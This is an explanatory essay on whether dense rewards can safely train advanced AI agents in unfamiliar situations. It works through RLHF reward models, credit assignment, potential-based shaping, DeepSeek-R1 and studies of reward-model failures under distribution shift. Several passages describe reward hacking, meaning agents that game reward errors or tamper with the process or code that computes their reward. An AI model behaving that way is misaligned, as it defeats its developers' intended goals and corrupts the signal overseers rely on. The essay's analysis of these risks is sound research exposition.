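# Can dense reward signals be supplied safely to advanced AI agents in situations outside their training?

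## What is a dense reward, and what makes a situation out of distribution?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring the actions it tries and making those that led to high scores more likely. Much of the method's early success came in games, which have a built-in score that most other tasks lack. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described this lack as an obstacle to using the method on real problems, because the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the task done.

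So somebody has to supply the number, and researchers disagree about whether people can keep doing so for advanced AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by taking one action after another. One argument is that nobody can supply it safely, because capable agents need frequent scores, but advanced agents will work in situations that no supervisor has judged before and that people cannot score accurately. The argument depends on the terms "dense reward", "out of distribution" and "safely", each of which has more than one meaning.

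### An agent with 500 steps to take

A hypothetical agent runs a materials research project to find a solid that conducts lithium ions well enough to replace the flammable liquid in a battery. The project takes 500 steps. At some steps, the agent reads a paper or runs a simulation. At others, it instructs a robot to mix powders, heat them in a furnace or measure the conductivity of a pellet. The only result anyone can be certain of comes after the last step, when technicians build a battery with the chosen material and charge and discharge it for several weeks.

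Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard vocabulary for such a problem. The *state* $s$ is the condition of the project at a given moment: which samples exist, what the instruments have shown, how much money is left. The agent's *policy* $\pi$ is its rule for choosing, in each state, the next action $a$. The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is the number that follows that action. Add up the rewards over the whole project and the sum is the *return*:

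$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,R(s_h,a_h)$$

Here $\tau$ is the full record of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps (500), and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Suppose the laboratory gives a reward of 1 if the battery passes its test, 0 if it fails, and nothing before the test. With $\gamma = 1$, a successful project has a return of 1. With $\gamma$ only slightly lower, at 0.99, success at the last step gives a return of just $0.99^{499}$, or about 0.007.

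The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows its policy $\pi$. In the undiscounted version of the battery project, this is the probability that the battery will pass. Suppose the agent's estimate is 0.4 after step 200, then falls to 0.1 when the best pellet cracks in the furnace at step 201. The agent can learn from this fall even though the reward was zero at both steps.

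Dense rewards and value functions are easy to confuse because both give a number at every step. A reward defines what counts as good, while a value function is a learned forecast of future rewards. The quality of that forecast is limited by the rewards and experience it was learned from.

### One score or five hundred

The pass-or-fail score is a *sparse* reward. A *dense* reward arrives at many points during the task, or in the extreme case after every step. For example, an agent might receive +0.2 for a well-chosen measurement and −0.5 for repeating a synthesis that has already failed twice.

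The difference grows with the length of the task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires, and observes that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as the horizon grows. *VICT* (2026) points out that training methods often apply that one signal equally to every action. If the battery passes, an afternoon wasted at step 90 gets the same credit as the decisive idea at step 310. Working out which actions deserve the credit is called credit assignment, and some methods, such as *Self-Credit* (2026), try to do it by deriving step-by-step signals from the final result.

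Some researchers call a reward "dense" if it gives partial credit, even when it arrives only at the end of the task. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips that fit a budget and a list of preferences. Their "dense" reward adds up partial scores for the constraints that the plan satisfies, while their "sparse" reward is 1 for a plan that satisfies all of them and 0 for any other. Both are calculated from the finished itinerary. The argument about supervising advanced agents concerns timing, because scoring an agent during the task requires a person or a system to assess unfinished work.

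### How a human judgement becomes a reward

A chemist might take a few days to score all 500 steps of one project by hand, but training uses a great many projects. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced the same difficulty with video games and simulated robots, where agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They asked people for a small number of judgements and trained a neural network, called a *reward model*, to predict the rest.

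Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. For each pair, they marked which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers left out the pairs that contractors could not compare. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of the raters' time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

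To turn these choices into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. It assumes that each extract has a hidden score $r$ and that the probability of someone preferring extract A to extract B depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

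An extract's score is the sum of the reward model's scores for its steps. Suppose a chemist compares two three-step extracts from the battery project. In A, the agent measures a pellet, gets an odd reading and repeats the measurement. In B, it accepts the odd reading and orders ten more pellets of the same composition. A half-trained reward model scores the steps of A at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, a total of 2.0, and the steps of B at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 1.0. The predicted probability that the chemist prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73.

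The chemist does prefer A. The loss, or penalty for the prediction, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. Had the chemist chosen B, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, here by raising A's score and lowering B's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model had given to the other answer. That probability is 0.27 here and would have been 0.73 had the chemist chosen B, so the more surprising answer would have changed the scores almost three times as much.

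Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless raters by assuming that 10% of answers are random. This assumption would lower the 0.73 to 0.71, and it caps the probability the model can assign to any choice at 95%.

The chemist compared whole extracts, but the fitted model assigns a reward to each step, including the many steps nobody looked at. A few hours of human comparisons therefore yield a dense reward that is mostly extrapolated.

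The scores also have no fixed zero. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that adding the same constant to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged. Adding 10 to both totals above still gives 0.73. A score of 2.0 therefore doesn't show that the work was acceptable. The chemist's choice establishes only that A was better than B, and both might have been poor.

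Rewards for language models are usually coarser. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the example of a user who asked two models who the South African president was. The user preferred the answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source over the one that named Jacob Zuma. The reward model then learns one score for each whole response. Whether a learned reward is dense depends on the unit it scores, so if engineers treated the complete record of the battery project as a single response, this method would give them a sparse reward.

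Once engineers have a reward model, they train the agent to maximise its output. Liu and colleagues write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it was before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the new policy's choices have moved from the old ones and charges for the distance at a rate $\tau$. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far enough may find responses that score well for bad reasons.

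### Whose distribution?

In statistics, a "distribution" describes how a set of cases is spread. For anything that learns from examples, a new case is *out of distribution* if it is unlike the past cases. Leike and colleagues note that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only for inputs from the distribution they were trained on. In the battery project, a new case can be compared with three sets of past cases: the situations in which the agent practised, the extracts on which engineers fitted the reward model, and the cases on which someone has checked the chemists' judgement.

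A situation can be new to the agent but familiar to the reward model. Suppose the laboratory installs a new furnace with different control software. The agent has never used it and may ruin a few samples. But the reward model receives only a short summary of what the robot made and measured, and these summaries look the same as before. The chemists can still judge the work easily too. The rewards therefore stay accurate, and the agent can learn from them. Leike and colleagues consider this kind of shift less severe than one that affects the reward model, because further training can sometimes repair the policy as long as the reward model is intact.

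The reward model's input can also be out of distribution. Suppose the furnace is the old one and the project is routine, but months of training have changed the agent's notes on its steps from terse to long, confident and full of statistics. A chemist would see at once that the extra material adds nothing. The reward model was not trained on notes like these, so its scores for them are unreliable.

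In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways this can happen. In a *prompt shift* the tasks change, as when they trained a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and then applied it to summaries of news articles. In a *response shift* the tasks stay the same but the answers come from a different source, either another model or a later version of the same one. The shift to a later version matters most for dense rewards, because it needs no change in the outside world. Every update that raises the agent's reward can also move its behaviour further from the extracts that people compared. Engineers can collect new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, but then people have to supply judgements fast enough to keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour.

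**The judge's case.** Suppose finally that every project ends with a forecast of how the material will hold up after ten years of use. The agent has written thousands of these forecasts, and engineers have fitted the reward model on thousands of comparisons that chemists made between them, so another forecast is an ordinary case for both. But nobody has waited ten years to check whether the chemists preferred the more accurate forecasts. The reward model may predict the chemists' choices almost perfectly and still reward the wrong forecasts, with the same bias each time.

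Leike and colleagues give several reasons why people may be unable to evaluate an outcome directly. Its effects may be delayed, or the material may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein.

Each problem needs a different fix. Practice helps an agent that faces an unfamiliar furnace, and new comparisons help a reward model that faces an unfamiliar style of note. More comparisons would not help with the ten-year forecasts, because they would only record the same untested opinions more precisely. So an experiment in which a reward model fails on new inputs is not, on its own, evidence that people would fail on them too.

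The argument against dense rewards is strongest when a situation is new to the agent, the reward model and the chemists at once. For example, at step 340 the agent might turn to a family of compounds that no laboratory has made. The agent has no practice with them, the reward model has no comparisons involving them, and the chemists have no record of judging them correctly.

### Two meanings of "safely"

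In one sense, a reward is safe if it does not teach the agent the wrong aims. Training increases whatever the reward measures. Suppose the laboratory gives the agent a small reward for each rise in a pellet's conductivity. Conductivity is easy to measure and usually goes with a good battery, but some materials conduct well in the first week and crumble by the fifth. An agent trained on that reward may learn to look for impressive early readings. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that reshaping a sparse signal to make it easier to learn from often makes it more likely to reward features that merely tend to accompany success. Reward hacking occurs when an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Leike and colleagues divide it into gaming, where the agent exploits an error in what the reward function favours, and tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the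 reward, for instance by altering the feedback or the code.

The other sense concerns how people obtain the signal. Ordinary feedback is reactive: a person judges something the agent has already done. This does no harm in a video game, because the researchers can restart the program. But some of the compounds in the battery project contain sulphur and give off hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, when they meet damp air. If the chemists can penalise exposing a compound to damp air only after it happens, they get an accurate reward in an unacceptable way. Leike and colleagues say the agent has to learn about unsafe states without visiting them.

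A laboratory can meet either requirement without meeting the other. The conductivity reward is harmless to collect but may teach the agent the wrong aim. With a penalty for leaking gas, the agent learns the right aim only after a leak has happened.

The two requirements are also in tension. To avoid the leak, the chemists must judge a plan or a description before the agent acts, and the reward model must give correct scores for states the agent has never reached. The reward model has the least data on those states, and the chemists have had the fewest chances to check their own judgments about them.

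## Do capable agents need dense rewards?

The difficulty of supplying dense rewards safely matters only if capable agents need them. The usual reason for thinking they do is that credit assignment is hard when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. The agent also has to earn that reward at least once before it can learn from it.

### Twenty choices and one reward

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options and succeeds only if all 20 are right. An agent that guesses will succeed with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about once in a million attempts. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the agent can't tell from its scores which choices were right. Now suppose a supervisor says after each choice whether it was right and lets the agent guess again if it was wrong. Each choice then takes one or two guesses, 1.5 on average, so the agent finishes the task in about 30 guesses.

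Engineers first train language models to predict enormous amounts of text, so the models don't start from guesswork. If such a model makes each choice correctly 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right in $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of its attempts, which is frequent enough to learn from. But on a task with 500 choices, the length of the hypothetical battery project, its chance of getting them all right is $0.95^{500}$, or about 7 in a trillion. To succeed in 36% of its attempts at the longer task, it would have to make each choice correctly 99.8% of the time.

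In real tasks an agent can recover from many mistakes, but this arithmetic treats every mistake as fatal. An agent that orders the wrong powder, for example, can order another. If a mistake would be fatal at only 20 of the 500 choices, the chance of success returns to 36%. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes can therefore learn much longer tasks from a reward given only at the end.

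Even when the reward arrives often, it does not identify which choices made an attempt fail. A failed attempt at the 20-choice task contains on average 1.6 wrong choices and more than 18 right ones, and all of them get the same bad score. Averaging over many attempts separates the right choices from the wrong ones. An attempt with a wrong first choice never succeeds, while one with a right first choice succeeds 38% of the time, so the right option ends up with the higher average score even though no choice is scored individually.

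The number of attempts this takes depends on how the choices combine. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analyses a task in which each choice adds its own share to a total, and the learner sees only one random pass-or-fail label whose average equals that total. In a simple version with 20 choices, the chance of a pass is the fraction of choices that are right. For an agent that guesses, getting one particular choice right raises the pass rate from 47.5% to 52.5%. Detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 1,600 attempts, and the same attempts serve for all 20 choices. With 500 choices, the difference shrinks to 0.2 percentage points and detecting it takes about a million attempts. If a pass instead required all 500 choices to be right, a guesser would need about $10^{150}$ attempts to pass once.

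Theorists have proved that agents can learn some tasks from sparse rewards, but that other tasks then require far more data. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can learn from a single good-or-bad label per attempt if the labels follow a formula of known form with unknown parameters. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for a wider class of tasks. The data it needs grows with the cube of the number of steps and with "coverability", a measure of how widely the agent's possible policies spread over different situations. If every sequence of choices leads to a different situation, 20 two-way choices already give a coverability of about a million, and the algorithm's guarantee is no better than that of guessing. Sparse rewards can also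 be hard to learn from in short tasks. The same paper describes a two-step task in which rewards given only at the end require exponentially more data than step-by-step rewards, because of the way the reward depends on its many inputs.

For an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that end-only labels require more data than step-by-step labels by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the task, provided the records cover the relevant situations well enough. That factor can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that training a system to check chains of $n$ reasoning steps takes roughly $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with end-only labels as with step labels. This ratio is about 6.7 for 20 steps, 21.7 for 100 and 80 for 500.

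### Turning one reward into many signals

An agent can also generate its own step-by-step signals from a sparse reward. The classic method is temporal-difference learning, which trains the value function, the agent's forecast of the reward still to come. After each step the agent compares its old forecast with the reward it has just received plus its new forecast, and moves the old one part of the way towards that sum:

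$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\big[R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]$$

In the battery project, the forecast fell from 0.4 to 0.1 when the best pellet cracked at step 201, and the reward at that step was zero. With $\gamma=1$, the temporal-difference error is the reward plus the new forecast minus the old one, or $0+0.1-0.4=-0.3$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the forecast for the earlier state moves in response. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, that forecast drops from 0.4 to 0.37. Many algorithms also use the error to score the action, so weeks before anyone tests a battery, the agent becomes less likely to heat a pellet that way again.

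No chemist judged step 201. Temporal-difference learning spreads the final reward over the steps without adding a separate standard for good work. Over a whole project, the errors add up to the final reward minus the first forecast. If the first forecast is 0.3 and the battery passes, earning a reward of 1, the errors total 0.7.

The method still needs successes to learn from. If all forecasts start at zero and no battery has ever passed, every error is zero. The first time a battery passes, only the forecast for the last state before the reward rises, to 0.1. The second time, the forecast for the state before that rises to 0.01. In this simplest version, each success extends the changes back one more step, so reaching the start of the project would take 500 successes. Other versions extend them back faster, but they all need at least one success to start.

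### Hints that leave the goal alone

Engineers can speed things up by adding hints to the reward, such as a bonus for a pellet that conducts well. Careless hints change what the agent is trying to do. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of hint that doesn't, known as potential-based shaping. The engineers choose a function $\Phi$, the potential, that gives each state a number for how promising it looks. At each step they add the following to the reward:

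$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

When the discounted bonuses are added up over a project of $H$ steps, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{H}\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the engineers give every final state a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the project started and not on anything the agent did. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy does not change.

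Suppose the potential is the conductivity of the current pellet on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma=1$. A pellet's conductivity rises from 0.1 to 0.4, falls back to 0.1 and rises to 0.4 again. A bonus equal to each rise would give the agent 0.6, and it could keep collecting more by spoiling and repairing pellets forever. Potential-based shaping also subtracts 0.3 for the fall, so the total is 0.3.

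The rule about final states matters too. Suppose the agent must choose between a material that conducts at 0.9 but has a 10% chance of passing the battery test and a sturdier one that conducts at 0.4 and has a 50% chance. If the agent keeps its bonus at the end, the first is worth $0.1+0.9=1.0$ and the second $0.5+0.4=0.9$, apart from a constant, so it picks the material that will probably fail the test. If the last step takes the bonus back, the two are worth 0.1 and 0.5, and the agent picks the sturdier one.

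The guarantee also requires the potential to depend only on the state, and the shaping to use the task's own discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any bonus of another form changes the best policy in some environment. Their theorem concerns the best policy, which a real agent may never learn. If the potential is poor, the agent may spend a long time exploring unhelpful actions. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, which would let the agent choose well by looking one step ahead, but engineers who had that function would have little need to train the agent.

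This helps with safety because errors in the hints slow training without changing the goal, though the end reward still has to be right.

*GraphHCA* (2026), a method for language-model agents, uses a closely related idea. Its potential is the logarithm of the probability of success from a state, and each step's score is the change in that logarithm. The cracked pellet, which cut the probability from 0.4 to 0.1, would score $\ln(0.1/0.4)=-1.39$. A step that raised it from 0.4 to 0.5 would score $+0.22$.

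### Training on final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that language models can learn without dense rewards. DeepSeek-AI trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and the right layout, but not for the quality of its reasoning.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divided the difference by the group's standard deviation, and applied the result to every token (word fragment) in the answer. If six of the 16 answers are correct and the layout rewards are equal, each correct answer gets $+1.29$ and each wrong one $-0.77$. If all 16 are wrong, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In the 500-choice task above, only about one group in nine billion would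 avoid this.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that the finished DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per answer on the 2025 AIME. So a single score can improve very long reasoning, at least when the model can go back and correct its mistakes.

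The starting model has to be good enough for sparse rewards to work. DeepSeek's researchers first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. Models with 32 billion or more did improve. The same training also raised a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics to 22.3%, against 7.9% for its conventionally trained counterpart, so size is not the only factor. Both results are consistent with the arithmetic, which implies that a sparse reward helps a model that already succeeds occasionally.

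The researchers also tried denser signals. PPO, an older algorithm, relies on a learned value function, and its $\lambda$ setting controls how heavily it does so. With $\lambda$ at the common value of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse on mathematics problems than DeepSeek's group comparison, but it did nearly as well at 1.0, where the final result counts in full for every token. DeepSeek-AI suggest that the result is hard to predict from a half-finished answer when the model keeps revising its work.

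The researchers also dropped reward models that score individual steps. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and it was hard to tell whether a step was correct, because labels from AI models could be unsatisfactory and human labelling would not scale. They wrote that using such a reward model inevitably led to reward hacking, and that retraining it took extra computing power. These objections are about resources and reliability, and they leave open whether rewarding steps is safer. The researchers added that their failure didn't show that the approach could never work.

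Reward models trained on complete answers can give inaccurate rewards when they score an answer as it is being written, because partial answers lie outside their training distribution (Zhang, 2025, *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*). Zhang proposes dividing the complete answer's score among its parts using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each part its average contribution across all the orders in which the parts could be added. The shares add up to the original score, but calculating them still requires scoring combinations with parts missing.

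DeepSeek's success depended on answers that a program could check. For general requests, including writing, the company used reward models of human preference. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The company did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluations took too long, and the model was only slightly better than its predecessor at those tasks.

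### A teacher for every token

If a better model already exists, it can supply a dense reward. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), researchers at the US company Thinking Machines had a student model write an answer and a stronger teacher model score each token. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the score is $\ln(0.05/0.5)=-2.3$. If the teacher gave it 0.6, the score is $+0.18$.

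One question was about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of thought but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier tokens. A reward given only at the end would have penalised every token equally.

Dense rewards can greatly reduce the computing power needed for training, though the published ratios compare different things. Alibaba's Qwen team started from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines tried to reproduce this result and reported a 9- to 30-fold reduction in computing power, but relative to an extrapolated run of ordinary imitation training. In another experiment, they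 trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computing power.

That last ratio leaves out the training of the teacher, which had learned the skill from a sparse reward before dense scores made it easy to copy. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward on a student with 1.7 billion parameters. Direct training on a sparse reward brought the student to 75.9% on a standard set of mathematics problems. Dense scores from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had itself trained on the sparse reward brought it to 79.3%, but the same teacher without that training brought it to only 71.5%. In another family of models, a teacher about nine times the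 student's size, also without sparse-reward training, produced worse results than training the student directly. A dense signal from a bigger model is therefore no use if that model isn't good at the task.

The most advanced agents have no better model to learn from. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) partly addresses this by using the same model as both teacher and student, and giving the teacher extra information about the solution. The teacher can then score every token even when all the student's attempts are wrong, a case in which a reward given only at the end provides no signal. But this requires someone to know the solution already, and nobody does when the task is to make a new material.

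### Agents that take a hundred turns

Agents that use tools face longer tasks than models that solve mathematics problems. According to Zhang's survey, a typical agent task takes 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns.

Much of the work published in 2026 tries to get more information from the final result. One approach compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. *Self-Credit* has the agent summarise its progress and cite the turns that mattered, then compares the cited actions between successful and failed attempts. *VICT* gives an action extra credit only when it can trace an observable link from that action to a particular part of the final check. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) trains agents with a reverse-to-forward curriculum. Reverse curricula start near the end of a task,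 where few choices remain, and move the starting point back as the agent improves. An agent that makes each choice correctly 95% of the time would earn the reward in about 36% of its attempts if it started with 20 choices left.

Signals for single steps are noisy because what happens after an action also depends on later actions and on luck. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each signal by the share of its variance that comes from the action itself. If the action accounts for a variance of 0.01 and later events for 0.04, the step's signal gets a weight of 0.2. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the mixture of whole-attempt and single-step credit according to how improbable the model's own response was. Both methods beat competing methods on simulated household chores and online shopping. These results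 are encouraging, but the simulations are small and researchers can restart them at will.

When they can't restart the task, the record may not contain the answer at all. Zhang proves this with a small example that can be applied to the battery laboratory. Suppose half the batches of powder are damp, but the written record doesn't show which. A sensor switches on a drying cycle for exactly those batches, and every pellet comes out well. Perhaps drying rescues damp powder and doesn't harm dry powder, so always drying would be better than never drying. Or perhaps damp powder is fine as it is and drying ruins dry powder, so never drying would be better. The record would be the same either way, so no calculation on it can show whether drying helps or harms. The laboratory could find out by trying both actions from the same restored state. Restoring a state is usually easy in software, but powder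 that has been through a furnace can't be returned to its earlier condition.

As of late 2026, developers combine these sources of information. For small models, they can add a teacher's scores to the task's own reward. LMSYS (2026), a group that builds open-source software for language models, has described a training framework that does this for each token. In their survey of long-running agents, Chen and colleagues found that researchers respond to uninformative end results by making denser signals, both to train agents and to evaluate them. They warn that training and evaluation signals based on the same assumptions about progress may share the same bias, so an evaluation could miss a fault that training had introduced.

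### Where agents still need a supervisor along the way

Capable agents do not always need a person or a reward model to keep scoring their unfinished work. They can learn without this on tasks where a program can reliably check the result, the agent can make very many attempts, and the starting model sometimes succeeds. The clearest examples are mathematics problems with known answers and code with good tests that run quickly. A dense signal may still help the agent on these tasks, but it can be derived from the end result.

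Capable agents still need dense rewards for long tasks that are slow, expensive or impossible to repeat. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. No laboratory can run that many battery projects with several weeks of testing after each one. A laboratory could train the agent on simulations or shorter projects and hope that the skill carries over. Otherwise, chemists have to judge the work before the result is in, and they are least reliable when the compounds are new.

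Some work, such as the ten-year forecasts, has no trustworthy check even at the end. The score is a chemist's opinion, whether the chemist gives it once or 500 times. With sparse rewards, the chemist makes fewer judgements, but each is just as likely to be wrong.

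## How do learned reward models perform outside their training data?

A reward model that predicts the chemists' judgements will have to score some work unlike any in the comparisons it learned from. In a *passive shift*, the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the reward model, as when users start asking about a new subject. Training an agent on the reward model's scores also causes a shift, because the agent learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including outputs that the model scores too highly.

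### One mistake in a thousand

Suppose a reward model scores 999 out of every 1,000 outputs correctly and gives the remaining one a far higher score than it deserves. An engineer who draws a single output has a 0.1% chance of getting a misleading score. Now suppose the engineer draws 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-$n$ sampling. If an overrated output beats every correctly scored one, the engineer ends up with an overrated output whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability

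$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

With 100 samples the probability is 9.5%, and with 5,000 it is 99.3%.

The usual test of a reward model would hardly detect this fault. It measures how often the model gives the higher score to the better of two outputs. Only about one random pair in 500 contains an overrated output, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

A low average error is not reassuring either. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary outputs is bad, and the reward model overrates each bad output by 100 points but scores the rest exactly. Its average error is 0.1 points on ordinary outputs but about 63 points on the outputs that best-of-1,000 sampling selects, because selection makes overrated outputs 632 times as common. Low error on the training data therefore guarantees good behaviour only if the agent's outputs stay close to that data, or if the error is small enough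 to remain tolerable after selection multiplies it.

Dense rewards create more opportunities for scoring errors. If the reward model overrates one step in 1,000, a 500-step project has a 39% chance of containing at least one overrated step, even before the agent trains on the scores. An agent that learns to repeat that step can collect the undeserved reward many times in one project.

### New prompts and new responses

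The first careful measurements of passive shift used models that are now old. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model trained on comparisons of English summaries. They machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

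| Source text (prompt) | Summary (response) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses, which training itself produces, did over three times as much damage to accuracy as unfamiliar prompts.

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This error matters because the agent learns from the size of the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 80% confidence corresponds to a difference of 1.39 between two scores, and 60% confidence to a difference of 0.41. If a model is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time, the difference in reward is therefore more than three times as large as it should be.

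LeVine and colleagues also changed words at random. When they changed a few words in the summaries, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, but when they changed many, its confidence fell too and its calibration became excellent. The model was therefore most overconfident about responses that differed only moderately from its training data, and an agent that changes gradually will produce those before it produces more unusual ones. Completely random source texts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model's judgments depended little on whether a summary matched its source. They warned that random words do not represent any real-world shift. Translation is more realistic, but a bad translation can change which summary is better.

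They also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the reward model's scores. Given one translated summary and one ordinary one, their detector ranked them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For translated source texts, it was correct 63% of the time.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested 69 shifts between training and test data, mainly on a reward model built from LLaMA-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters. The reward model often performed well even when the test data was very different from its training data. For example, after training on Python programming tasks, it picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

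The researchers designed other shifts to reveal particular mistakes. In one set of examples, the instructions mentioned a reward for disobeying them, such as 100 dollars for answering in capital letters despite an instruction not to. The reward model gave higher scores to the disobedient answers. It also scored accurate answers above inaccurate ones when the instruction asked for an inaccurate one.

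These failures suggest that the model had learned to recognise features that usually accompany following instructions. Clymer and colleagues compared its choices with those of a simple rule that picks whichever response the original language model gave a higher probability. The reward model's choices matched the rule's on 70% of the test examples and were correct on only 66%. Larger models did better on distant subjects but, on average, no better on the examples designed to expose mistakes.

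Distance from the training data was a poor predictor of where the model would fail. The model did worst where two properties that had occurred together in training no longer did, as might happen with conductivity and durability in a new family of battery compounds.

The way engineers obtain a reward also affects how well it carries over to unfamiliar data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Engineers can still calculate an implicit reward from how much more probable a response is under the trained policy than under the starting model. Lin and colleagues compared these implicit rewards with ordinary reward models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ordinary model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on familiar data and in over 90% of those on unfamiliar data. The accuracy gap averaged 3% and was at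 most 7%.

Even a modest gap between the two kinds of reward affected training. Lin and colleagues used each kind to train a small model for two more rounds on new prompts, then had its answers compared with GPT-4's, correcting for length. The model trained with the ordinary reward model won 13.9% of the comparisons, and the model trained with the other kind of reward won 11.1%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark on which leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. About 70% of its prompts are previously unused questions from real users. But models must also pick the one good answer from four, instead of from two as in the original. A model that picks the better of two answers 90% of the time would pick the good answer from four only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent, so the format alone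 could explain most of the fall. The top model averaged 84%, but it scored 98% at spotting off-topic answers and 66% at checking precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

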